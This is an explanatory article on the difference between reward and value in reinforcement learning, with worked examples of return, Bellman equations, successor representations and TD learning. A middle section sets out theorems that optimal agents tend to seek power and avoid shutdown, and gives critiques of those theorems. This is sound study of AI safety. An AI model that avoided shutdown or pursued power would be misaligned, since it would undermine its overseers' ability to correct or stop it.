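# The difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning

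## What reward, return, policy and value mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward is the number the program receives at one step. Value is the discounted sum of future rewards it can expect from its current situation if it keeps behaving in a given way. For example, a chess move that captures nothing can earn no reward but lead to a winning position, which has high value.

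The terms reward, return, policy and value come from the theory of Markov decision processes, which deals with sequential decisions under uncertainty. The definitions below mostly follow a standard account, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook (2018).

### Agent, state, action and reward

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. They interact in discrete time steps. At step t, the agent observes the state Sₜ, a description of the current situation, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment responds with a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number that may be negative, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. This produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, and so on. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as individual games or trips through a maze, each ending at a terminal state. The theory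 also assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property), so the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

Reward defines what the agent is meant to achieve. A designer might give a robot +1 for each empty can it collects and zero the rest of the time, or give a maze-running agent −1 for every step before it escapes, so that the fastest escape has the highest total. Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of reward as outside the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside a robot's body, because an agent that could change its reward at will would have no fixed task. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. They present this as a working assumption and grant that the framework may not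 suit every problem of learning to make decisions.

Here is a task small enough to work out by hand. The agent begins at a state named Start.

| From | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | snack room; the episode ends | 1 |
| Start | right | key room | 0 |
| Key room | go on | door | 0 |
| Key room | leave | the episode ends | 0 |
| Door | open | treasure room; the episode ends | 10 |

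Each action always has the result shown in the table. "Left" gives a next reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, so "left" is better if only the next reward counts.

### Return and the discount factor

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent actually receives from some step onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. (Sutton and Barto call it the "discount rate"; Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short handbook article, has "discount factor".) The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times, and the one after that γ² times. With γ = 0.9, the three routes from Start have these returns:

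- left: 1
- right, then leave: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0
- right, go on, open: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

The treasure is the third reward on its route, so its value of 10 is multiplied by 0.9 twice, giving 8.1, still far more than the snack's 1. The ranking depends on γ, however. The treasure route returns 10γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is above roughly 0.32. At γ = 0 the agent is what Sutton and Barto call "myopic". It considers only the next reward, so it chooses the snack.

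Barto gives a mathematical reason for discounting, which is that it is the simplest way to handle a task that may never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − γ), or 10, when γ is 0.9. If every episode is sure to finish, γ can be 1. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, adds the practical reason that a longer delay usually makes a reward less certain.

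The choice of γ also affects whether the agent has any reason to reach a reward sooner. Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells between two exits, where entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. With γ = 1, stepping up or down from the middle cell is equally good, because an agent that steps up can still go back and collect the full 1 later. With γ = 0.9, stepping down is worth 0.9 and stepping up is worth 0.729. Murphy treats γ as a design decision, just like the reward.

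### Policy, value and advantage

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

E stands for the average over all the chance outcomes, both in the agent's choices and in the environment's responses. Santana distinguishes return from value. Return is what one run yields, and value is a prediction of return, averaged over all the runs that could follow. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at Start and, whenever it goes right, carries on to the treasure. Half its runs return 1 and half return 8.1, so the value of Start under this policy is 4.55, even though no single run returns that amount.

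The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For the coin-tossing agent, Q(Start, left) is 1 and Q(Start, right) is 8.1. The advantage compares an action with that average:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

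Going right therefore has an advantage of +3.55, and going left has one of −3.55. Murphy notes that the advantages in a state always average to zero under the policy, so a positive advantage means that an action is better than the agent's average choice in that state, though it may still be a bad action.

Value depends on the agent's policy, while the reward for a given move does not. Sutton and Barto show this on a grid of 25 cells with γ = 0.9. Any move out of cell A earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Any move out of cell B earns 5 and takes it to a cell nearer the middle. Bumping into the outer wall gives a reward of −1, and all other moves give 0. If the agent moves at random, A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent lands beside a wall and is likely to hit it. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward of 5, because the agent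 lands where it has a fair chance of reaching A or B again. Under the best possible policy, the agent walks straight back to A and earns another 10 every fifth step, which raises A's value to 24.4 even though the reward for leaving A is still 10.

Sutton and Barto describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. In humans, they compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased we are with our situation. They call rewards "in a sense primary" and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward. Without rewards there would be nothing to predict, and an agent estimates values only to get more reward.

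The agent chooses actions based on values, because the actions that lead to the states of highest value bring the most reward over time. Values are harder to obtain than rewards, because the environment supplies rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them.

Philosophers make much the same contrast with the older terms "terminal goal" and "instrumental goal". A terminal goal is something wanted for itself, and an instrumental goal is something wanted because it leads to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals, and a state that matters only as a means to those goals has value but no reward. The treasure is a terminal goal, and the key is an instrumental one.

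Everyday English blurs the distinction between reward and value, even in careful texts. Murphy writes that the agent uses the reward function to "measure the value of performing an action", in the same sentence that introduces the value function as a separate concept. The context makes the meaning clear enough in this case, but in looser writing it often does not.

### The Bellman equation

The return has a simple property: it equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

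V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

In words, a state's value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The whole future, however long, enters through that one term for the next state. Written out in full, with p(s′,r|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, the equation is:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′,r|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

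The equation can be checked against the grid's central cell, which has a value of 0.7 under the random policy. Its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Every move from the centre has a reward of 0, so the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

There is one such equation for each state, and for a given policy the value function is their only solution. A related version describes the best achievable values, which the literature writes as V*. It replaces the average over the policy's actions with the maximum over all available actions:

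V*(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV*(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

An agent that knows V* and what each action leads to can act optimally by looking one step ahead, since V* already accounts for all later rewards. Barto points out that if the agent knows the corresponding action values, Q*, it can choose the action with the highest value without looking ahead.

Solving the equations outright is rarely practical because it requires exact knowledge of the environment and a manageable number of states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve it this way. Most agents therefore learn approximate values from experience.

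### Two points of usage

In the key-room example, the agent receives a reward on entering a state, and the state's value counts only the rewards that come afterwards. Entering the treasure room therefore gives a reward of 10, but the room has a value of 0 because nothing follows it. Sutton and Barto likewise treat the value of a terminal state as always zero, and the exit in Murphy's corridor gives a reward of 1 on entry but has a value of 0.

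Some papers include a state's own reward in its value. Marklund and colleagues attach rewards to states and begin their sum with the current state's reward. They also subtract the best achievable average reward from every term, because they study tasks that never end. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical study of when the best policy is to keep options open, also starts from an inclusive definition. It then subtracts the current state's reward when measuring power, because the agent has no control over "its initial presence" there. Under the inclusive definition, the treasure room would have a value of 10. When reward depends only on the state, the inclusive value of s is R(s) + γV(s), where R(s) is the state's reward and V(s) is the value as defined above. It helps to check which definition each paper uses before comparing their numbers,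 since a state with a large reward will look valuable under the inclusive definition but may look worthless under the other.

Authors also differ in the time index they give the reward for action Aₜ. Sutton and Barto write Rₜ₊₁ because the reward arrives together with the next state, while others write Rₜ.

Here, "intrinsic reward" means the reward for being in a state, regardless of where it leads, which is 1 for the snack room and 0 for the key room. Sutton and Barto use "intrinsic" in this sense when they describe rewards as fixing the "immediate, intrinsic desirability" of states. Much of the literature uses "intrinsic reward" for a bonus, often inspired by curiosity, that encourages the agent to explore, and calls the task's own reward "extrinsic". According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), designers usually either add the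 bonus to the extrinsic reward or replace the extrinsic reward with it. According to a survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common approach is a weighted sum of the two, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 to set the balance. The survey traces the idea of intrinsic reward to the psychologist Harry Harlow's observation in 1950 that monkeys would work at puzzles without any outside incentive.

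Suppose a designer gave the agent a bonus of 0.5 for its first visit to the key room because the room was new. The bonus would be an intrinsic reward in the curiosity sense, although the task itself still gives no reward for being there. By the definitions above, it is also an ordinary reward, since it is a number received at one step, and an agent can learn to predict sums of such bonuses as it can with any other reward.

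Work on language models has since broadened the meaning of the phrase further. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to rewards that come from a model's own outputs, either from agreement among several of its answers or from its confidence in one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise uses "intrinsic" for confidence computed from the model's predicted probabilities, and warns that training on such a signal can push confidence away from correctness. Such a confidence score is still a reward in the technical sense, because it grades an answer the model has already produced and does not forecast later rewards.

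## Why a state that pays nothing can have high value

The key room gives no reward, but under the best policy it has a value of 9 because the agent goes on from there to the treasure. The Bellman equation gives this value, and in a task this small, the simplest way to solve the equation is to work backwards from the end.

### Working backwards from the treasure

With γ = 0.9 and the best action in every state, the values are:

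- Treasure room: nothing follows, so the value is 0.
- Door: opening it gives a reward of 10 and leads to the treasure room, so the value is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.
- Key room: going on gives 0 and leads to the door, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving is worth 0, so the agent goes on and the value is 9.
- Start: going right gives 0 and leads to the key room, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going left is worth 1, so the agent goes right and the value is 8.1.

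| State | Reward on entering | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 8.1 |
| Snack room | 1 | 0 |
| Key room | 0 | 9 |
| Door | 0 | 10 |
| Treasure room | 10 | 0 |

The two rooms that give a reward have no value because the episode ends as soon as the agent collects it, so only states that give no reward have value. In a task that continues, a state can have both. On the grid in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, cell A gives a reward of 10 and has a value of 24.4 under the best policy. The central cell gives no reward but has a value of 17.8 under the same policy, because A is three moves away and 0.9³ × 24.4 = 17.8.

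The values rise from 8.1 to 9 to 10 along the route to the treasure, although the agent receives no reward until the last move. An agent that follows the values one step at a time will therefore reach the treasure.

### Changing the policy, the discount or the cost

A state's value depends on what the agent does, so it can change while every reward stays the same. Suppose the agent leaves the key room with probability one half. Going on is worth 9 and leaving is worth 0, so the room's value falls to 4.5. If the agent always leaves, the value is 0.

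Going right from Start can be the better choice even if the agent often fails to go on from the key room. If it goes on with probability p, going right is worth 8.1p, which is more than the snack's 1 as long as p is above roughly 0.12, or about one time in eight.

In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke gives the same reward, −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes the player will need from there. A player who only putts needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6. With the best choice of clubs, two drives and a putt, its value is −3. A putter cannot get the ball out of a sand trap, so a trap has a value of minus infinity for the player who only putts.

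When the discount factor γ is below about 0.32, the agent prefers the snack, even though the key room may still have a value above 1. At γ = 0.2, for example, the key room has a value of 10γ = 2, twice the reward for the snack. But at Start the agent discounts that value by one more step, to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it takes the snack.

In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent repeatedly faces the same choice between left and right, forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 and then 2. Always going left has a value of 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right has a value of 2γ/(1 − γ²). These values are equal at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the value is about 5.3 for left and 9.5 for right, even though the move to the right always gives a reward of 0.

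The best step can even have a negative reward. Suppose entering the key room gives a reward of −2. Going right is then worth −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1, still far more than the snack's 1. The snack becomes the better choice only when the penalty for entering exceeds 7.1. The key room's value stays at 9 whatever the penalty, because the agent receives the penalty on the way in.

It also matters whether zero is a low or high reward compared with the rest of the task. Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises concerns adding the same constant c to every reward. If the task never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and does not change their ranking, so a reward of zero has no special meaning. If episodes end, the ranking can change, because longer routes collect the constant more often. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the key-room example lowers the value of the three-step treasure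 route from 8.1 to −5.45 and that of the one-step snack route from 1 to −4, so the agent now does best to finish quickly.

### Value as discounted visits multiplied by reward

Value can also be written in a form that separates where the agent goes from what it earns there. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that follow it. For a given policy, M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. The current visit counts as 1, a visit one step later counts as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on. The value of s is then a sum over all states:

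V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s,s′) r(s′)

Here r(s′) is the expected next reward when the agent is in s′, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the average one-step reward. For the key-room example under the best policy, the numbers are:

| Starting from | Visits to Start | Visits to key room | Visits to door | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Key room | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
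| Door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| *Expected next reward* | 0 | 0 | 10 | |

The table omits the rooms where the episode ends, since no reward follows them. Only the door has a next reward above zero, so each value is the expected discounted number of visits to the door, multiplied by 10. From the key room that number is 0.9, so the room's value is 9.

The discounted number of visits to a state can exceed 1 if the agent returns to it. On Sutton and Barto's grid, the best policy returns to cell A every five steps, so the expected number of discounted visits to A, starting from A, is 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + … ≈ 2.44. Multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the 24.4 quoted above.

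In matrix notation, the successor representation is M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relates it to the "fundamental matrix", a much older tool for studying Markov chains. The inverse equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, in which each term covers one step further ahead than the last. M depends on the environment, the policy and the discount factor, but not on reward.

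Dayan was interested in how far an agent should generalise from one state to another. He argued that this should depend on how similar the states' successors are. For example, two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close together on a map, but they may lead to quite different places and so should have quite different values. He also showed that an agent can learn the successor representation with the same temporal-difference methods it uses to estimate values from experience.

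Separating visits from rewards is useful when one of them changes. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) points out that an agent can relearn either one and keep the other. If the reward for the treasure drops from 10 to 5, the agent can multiply its existing visit counts by the new reward and get values of 4.05, 4.5 and 5 without walking the route again.

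This works for any reward function, but, as Murphy notes, only with the policy fixed. If the treasure shrinks to 1, the table gives Start a value of 0.81, which is correct for an agent that still goes right, but the best policy is now to go left for the snack. A change in the environment is a worse problem. If the door jams, the stored visit counts are wrong, and they still give the key room a value of 9. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes the same weakness and cites experiments in which people showed it too.

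### Getting the reward back from the value

The Bellman equation also works in reverse. If the values are known, subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the expected next reward:

r(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

For the best policy in the key-room example, this gives:

- Start: 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0
- Key room: 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0
- Door: 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10

The agent that leaves the key room half the time has values of 4.05 at Start, 4.5 in the key room and 10 at the door. After the key room, it is equally likely to reach the door or end the episode, so the next value averages 5, and the reward for the key room is again 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The reward for Start is also 0, since 4.05 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0. Two different sets of values therefore give the same rewards.

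Reward and value differ by the term γE[V(Sₜ₊₁)], which depends on the discount factor, the environment's dynamics and the policy. The difference disappears if γ is 0 or in states like the door, where nothing of value comes next. In all other cases, working out a state's reward from its value requires knowing where the agent goes next.

An observer who calculates rewards from values can get them wrong by assuming the wrong policy. Suppose the observer knows the values under the best policy but believes that the agent leaves the key room half the time. The observer would calculate a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the key room, when the actual reward is zero.

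When a policy chooses between actions at random, the calculation gives only the average of their rewards. An agent that tosses a coin at Start and otherwise acts optimally has a value of 4.55 there, and the formula gives 4.55 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.5, halfway between the rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right. Using action values instead gives each reward separately: 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 for left and 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for right.

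### States that keep options open

The key room is valuable here because of where the treasure is. But it would tend to be valuable even if the rewards were placed at random, because the agent has more choice there. Suppose γ = 1 and the only rewards are at the three endings (the snack room, the exit from the key room and the treasure room), each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Going left gives the agent the snack room's reward, which averages 1/2. Going right lets it choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is the best choice with probability 2/3.

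The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). The chance that all n fall below some number x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ, and averaging this over x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(n + 1). The average is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 10/11 for ten, with each extra option adding less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a set of theorems. They hold the environment fixed, let the reward function vary, and measure a state's "power" by its optimal value averaged over reward functions. Their formula starts from the inclusive definition of value, but in the terms used here it comes to:

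Power(s) = (1 − γ) × the average of V*(s) over reward functions

The factor 1 − γ converts a discounted sum into an average reward per step. In the simplest cases, the agent ends up in a final state and collects that state's reward at every step from then on. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, a state that can lead to n such final states has a power of about n/(n + 1).

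The successor representation explains why more options help. For each policy, it gives a row of discounted visits from a starting state to every state. The starting state's value under that policy is the sum of those visits, each multiplied by the reward of the state visited. Its optimal value is the highest value any available row gives. If state A offers every row that state B offers and some others, B's optimal value cannot be higher than A's under any reward function.

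Usually, though, two states lead to different places, and some reward functions favour one while others favour the other. The theorem applies when swapping some pairs of states turns every useful row available from B into a row available from A. Turner and colleagues prove that in this case, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states give A more power than B as give B more power than A. The proof pairs each shuffling that favours B with one that favours A, which is produced by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

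A related theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions, each of which the agent can reach only through the corresponding action. If the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything possible in the second, the first action is optimal for at least as many shufflings as the second.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, illustrates the idea with tic-tac-toe. It replaces the usual scoring with a random reward for each final board. In one position, a certain move continues the game and leaves five final boards reachable, while every other move ends the game immediately. If the agent gives enough weight to future reward, the move that continues the game is optimal for half of the reward functions, and each of the other moves is optimal for a tenth.

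In the paper's running example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can settle permanently in one state on the left, in two on the right, or in the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues proved that, when the agent maximises its average reward per step, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shufflings of any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli raised this lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which matches the share of settling states that are not shutdown (three of four). In Pac-Man, where the agent can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

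The copy must match in timing as well as in number, as the random version of the key-room example shows. The snack room is one step from Start, while the other endings are two and three steps away. With γ = 0.9, going right is the best choice for about 57% of draws, down from 67% without discounting. Once γ falls below about 0.82, the snack room is the best choice more often than going right, even though going right leads to two endings. The theorem that covers all discount factors does not apply here because the extra options take longer to reach.

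An action that leads to a more powerful state is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which, under uniform rewards, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest the more powerful state is a detour. The blog post gives a similar example about travel. Driving to the nearest airport is usually a good first step for someone who has to reach a random place on Earth, but not for someone with a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

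Options also add value only if the agent can use them. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that can go left, towards two endings, or right, towards three. Two of the three endings on the right are hidden, because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent picks the best of all five endings and averages 5/6. An agent that has not found the two hidden endings averages 3/4, and one that acts at random averages 1/2. For the agent that has not found the hidden endings, going left offers more power, because it can choose between two endings there and knows how to reach only one on the right.

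### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries and a finite number of states. The agent must be able to observe every state, and rewards must depend only on the state. "Most" means most shufflings, counted equally, although people who design reward functions do not choose shufflings at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

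"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" connects its results to AI safety, because an agent that a person can switch off has fewer options once it is off. The paper also conjectures, without proving it, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. It cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

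In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli try to remove the assumption of optimality. They consider decision-making procedures ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience, and find that a procedure only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. This makes the result more relevant to trained agents, but it still describes a tendency across many possible settings, and a particular training run uses only one.

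In May 2023, Turner added a note to the original blog post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to the post's account of what reward functions do. The theorems describe the optimal policy, which collects the most reward under a given reward function. Training, however, uses reward to adjust the network that picks the actions, and the trained network may behave quite differently from the optimal policy. A state can therefore have a high optimal value under most reward functions even if a trained agent has no tendency to go there.

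Thorstad (2026) raises a different problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique. Power in this technical sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to help people or drink green tea would also benefit from it. Whether gaining it would harm anyone depends on what the agent wants, and the theorems don't settle that.

Thorstad also questions the practice of counting states. In one thought experiment, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it, so designers could make an agent safe by offering it a Dreamland. If that seems implausible because an intelligent agent would see all those states as much the same,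 it is equally doubtful that the agent would avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

A hundred Dreamland states with independent rewards have an average best reward of n/(n + 1) = 100/101, or about 0.99. If all hundred share the same reward, the average is 1/2, the same as for one state. The proof still holds, but the conclusion depends on how finely the model divides up the outcomes and on whether their rewards vary independently.

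His remaining objection is that shuffled rewards reveal little about any actual agent. An agent whose highest reward comes from shutting down will shut down, even if most shufflings of its rewards would have led it to do something else. The shufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Being able to write down the reversed preference doesn't show that the person could easily have had it. He argues that whether an AI system could easily have had different rewards depends on how it learns and what it learns from, and the theorems model neither.

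## How agents learn actions with no immediate payoff

The values calculated so far came from a complete description of the task, which a learning agent doesn't have when it starts. The agent observes the states it visits and the rewards it receives, but the reward of 10 for opening the door doesn't indicate which earlier moves helped. Working out which steps deserve credit for a later reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

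*Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, compares the agent's problem to that of a dog whose owner comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to work out which of the day's actions the owner meant. The textbook also describes a small game in which monsters damage the agent, and a damaged agent receives a penalty if a monster catches it again. A repair station undoes the damage but gives no reward, so visiting it seems pointless until the agent has learned that damage leads to penalties. The agent has to learn this without any concept of damage, because it observes only its reward and which of 250 states it is in.

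An agent that learns only from the next reward cannot solve this problem. In the key-room example, it always takes the snack, however much experience it has. If someone led the agent to the treasure a thousand times, it would learn that opening the door gives 10, but its average next reward for going right from Start would still be 0.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls maximizing immediate reward a "tactical" objective, a term from the engineer Paul Werbos, and contrasts it with a "strategic" one that counts long-term consequences. He points out that most steps bring no reward, and that taking an immediate reward can rule out a better one later, as the snack does by ending the episode. His solution gives the agent a second signal at every step, calculated from its own predictions of future reward.

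### Temporal-difference learning, step by step

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps an estimate V(s) of each state's value and adjusts it after every move. Sutton and Barto's textbook sets out the method in the chapters from *Monte Carlo Methods* onward. In its simplest form, TD(0), the rule is:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the state the agent has just left, R is the reward for the move, and S′ is the new state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate changes. The expression in brackets, called the TD error, is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of S′, minus the estimated value of S. A positive error means the move turned out better than the agent had estimated.

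The rule uses the Bellman equation with estimates in place of true values. Updating one estimate from another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. In every episode the agent goes right, continues and opens the door, updating each state's estimate as it leaves that state.

In the first episode, the moves out of Start and the key room give no reward and lead to states with an estimate of 0, so no estimates change. Opening the door gives a reward of 10, so the TD error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, and the door's estimate rises by half of that, to 5.

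In the second episode, Start's estimate stays at 0 again because the key room's estimate is still 0 when the agent arrives there. The move from the key room to the door gives no reward, but its TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the key room's estimate to 2.25. The door's estimate rises to 7.5.

In the third episode, the move from Start to the key room has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 0 = 2.025, so the estimate for Start rises to 1.0125. Because the agent has gone right every time, this is its estimate of the value of going right. The estimate now exceeds the snack's 1, although the move has never earned any reward.

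| After episode | Start | Key room | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.0125 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| *True value* | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The TD errors move backwards along the route. At the door they shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 as the agent learns to expect the treasure, while errors appear in the key room and then at Start. Barto describes the same pattern for any task with a single reward at the end, and compares it to recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Learning stops when the predictions are correct and all the errors are zero.

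An agent can improve one guess by moving it towards another because, as Barto explains, the target contains one real reward that the old estimate did not. He likens the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy, TD(0) converges to the true values if the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, keeps visiting every state, and shrinks the step size at a suitable rate.

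### Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action in every state, so the agent can choose without knowing where each action leads. Its rule is:

Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′,a) − Q(S,A)]

In the key-room example, the agent stores five estimates: two for Start, two for the key room and one for the door. If it repeats the treasure route, the estimates for the actions it takes follow the table above, and the estimate for going right from Start reaches 1.0125 in the third episode. The estimate for going left rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 as the agent tries it, and never exceeds 1. After the third episode on the treasure route, the agent can pick the action with the larger estimate.

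An agent left to itself would take much longer, because it would find the snack first. A common way to make it explore is to have it pick a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1, an agent that has already found the snack goes right in only 5% of episodes. In the key room, both estimates are still 0, so it goes on only half the time. It needs 40 episodes on average to reach the treasure for the first time, and another 40 to get there again and raise the estimate for going on. After about 20 more, it goes right again, and the estimate for that action overtakes the estimate for the snack. The whole process takes about 100 episodes, and the agent learns something about the treasure in only a handful of them.

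Because the Q-learning rule takes a maximum, the agent learns about the best policy even while following another one. If the agent left the key room half the time, TD(0) would estimate the room's value under that behaviour, which is 4.5. Q-learning stores 9 for going on and 0 for leaving, and passes the 9 back to Start. Methods that learn about a policy other than the one they follow are called off-policy.

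A grid task in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows a drawback of Q-learning. The agent walks from one corner to another beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling off. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the agent sometimes falls because it still explores 10% of the time. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. It learns a longer path away from the edge, so the agent collects more reward during training. The two methods learn different paths under the same reward rules because they estimate the values of different policies.

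An actor-critic method has two components. The critic stores an estimated value for each state and learns it by temporal-difference (TD) learning. The actor stores a preference for each action, which determines how likely the agent is to choose it. After each move, a positive TD error raises the critic's estimate for the state and the actor's preference for the action just taken, and a negative error lowers both.

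In the third episode of the example, going right from Start gives no reward but has a TD error of 2.025, so the actor strengthens that action. If the agent goes left next time, it gets a reward of 1 for the snack, but the TD error is 1 + 0 − 1.0125 = −0.0125, so the actor slightly weakens that action. Once the critic has learned Start's true value of 8.1, the TD error for going left is −7.1. If the critic's values are correct for the current policy, the average TD error for an action equals its advantage.

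In Barto's terms, the actor can keep learning tactically, from one immediate signal per step, because the critic has already included the long-term consequences in that signal.

| Method | What the agent stores |
|---|---|
| Learning from the next reward only | An average next reward for each action |
| TD(0) | A value for each state |
| Q-learning | A value for each action in each state |
| Actor-critic | A value for each state and a preference for each action |

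### From Samuel's checkers program to Sutton's random walk

The idea of learning from successive predictions is older than the term "temporal difference". *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned to evaluate board positions. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, Arthur Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and finished the first version that learned in 1955.

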